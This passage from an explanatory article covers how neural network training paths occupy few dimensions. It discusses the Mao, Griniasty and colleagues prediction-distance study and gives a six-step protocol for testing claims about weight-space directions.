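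The chance level is particularly high for another collection trained mostly from scratch, 20 StyleGAN2 image generators. Kaushik and colleagues treated each 3 by 3 filter in these networks as a list of nine numbers. Reordering neurons can't change the order of the numbers in this list, because rearranging the positions inside a filter produces a different convolution, as *Interfaces and Modules* notes. But two random six-dimensional subspaces of a nine-dimensional space have a mean squared overlap of 67%.

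### Comparing predictions instead of weights

Comparing networks by their predictions avoids the problem of neuron order, because every classifier assigns probabilities to the same labels for the same images. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared the predictions of networks with different numbers of weights. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, covering fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, several optimizers and ten random seeds. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which produced 151,407 models.

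They measured the distance between two models over N images as

d = −(1/N) Σ_n ln Σ_c √(p_n(c) q_n(c))

where p_n(c) and q_n(c) are the probabilities that the two models give to class c for image n. Identical predictions have a distance of zero. If there are two classes and the models give them probabilities of 90% and 10% in opposite orders, the distance is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51.

A method related to PCA then placed all the models in a space that preserves these distances. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the "explained stress" on the training images and 63% on the test images. In a smaller experiment with 792 models on ImageNet, the figure was 84%. Explained stress squares the eigenvalues before adding them up, so it isn't an energy share. By this measure, the first three dimensions of a single centred random walk would account for 92%.

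Many runs rule out random walks as the explanation, which a single run can't do. If 2,296 unrelated random walks left the same starting point, each would need its own dimensions, and the best three dimensions would account for less than 0.1% of the stress. Mao and colleagues' networks must therefore have moved in similar ways.

Some similarity between the paths was inevitable, since nearly all the networks began by giving every class about the same probability and ended close to the correct labels. But they also departed from the shortest path between those points in similar ways. Networks that had first memorized random labels soon joined the others when they began training on the correct ones. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Different starting weights had little effect.

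*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses linear models to argue that the low dimension comes from the task. That would explain why the paths agree across architectures, and it fits the theory that the data determines the order of learning. The strongest directions in weight space could still differ between networks, since two networks can make the same predictions throughout training while their weight changes stay perpendicular.

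### A measurement protocol

A claim about the relative growth of directions would be much easier to assess if researchers took these steps in order.

1. **Fix the choices beforehand.** Write down the kind of rows, the centring, the window, the layers, the ratio and any cutoff, along with the result that would count against the claim. If a choice requires data, make it on separate runs and leave those runs out of the test.

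2. **Put a matched null model through the same calculation.** For displacements, compare the real path with 99 of the sign-flipped paths described earlier. A path without consistent drift would have a larger leading share than all 99 only about 1% of the time.

3. **Train several seeds, and count runs instead of windows.** If an effect is equally likely to go either way, four seeds will all agree by chance one time in eight, and six seeds one time in 32. Fine-tuning experiments also need more than one pretrained model, because all the seeds of one model have the same starting weights.

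4. **Vary the data order and labels separately.** A seed often fixes both the starting weights and the order of examples. Changing one at a time shows which of them a direction depends on. Random labels, or random rewards in reinforcement learning, then show how much of the pattern remains when there is nothing general to learn.

5. **Predict something held out.** For the small language model Pythia-70M, Honarvar ranked the directions using one portion of a text collection and measured how well they reproduced the model's changing outputs on another. This guards against choosing directions that suit particular texts, but both measurements come from one run. Predicting later training, or a different run, is a harder test.

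6. **Intervene, with random directions as a control.** Honarvar suppressed the leading directions while small transformers learned pattern completion, and their accuracy on held-out sequences fell. It didn't fall when Honarvar suppressed control directions matched for energy and for the weight matrices they affected. The matching is essential, because an ordinary random direction in a space of millions of dimensions contains almost none of the movement, and removing it would do no harm however the network learns.
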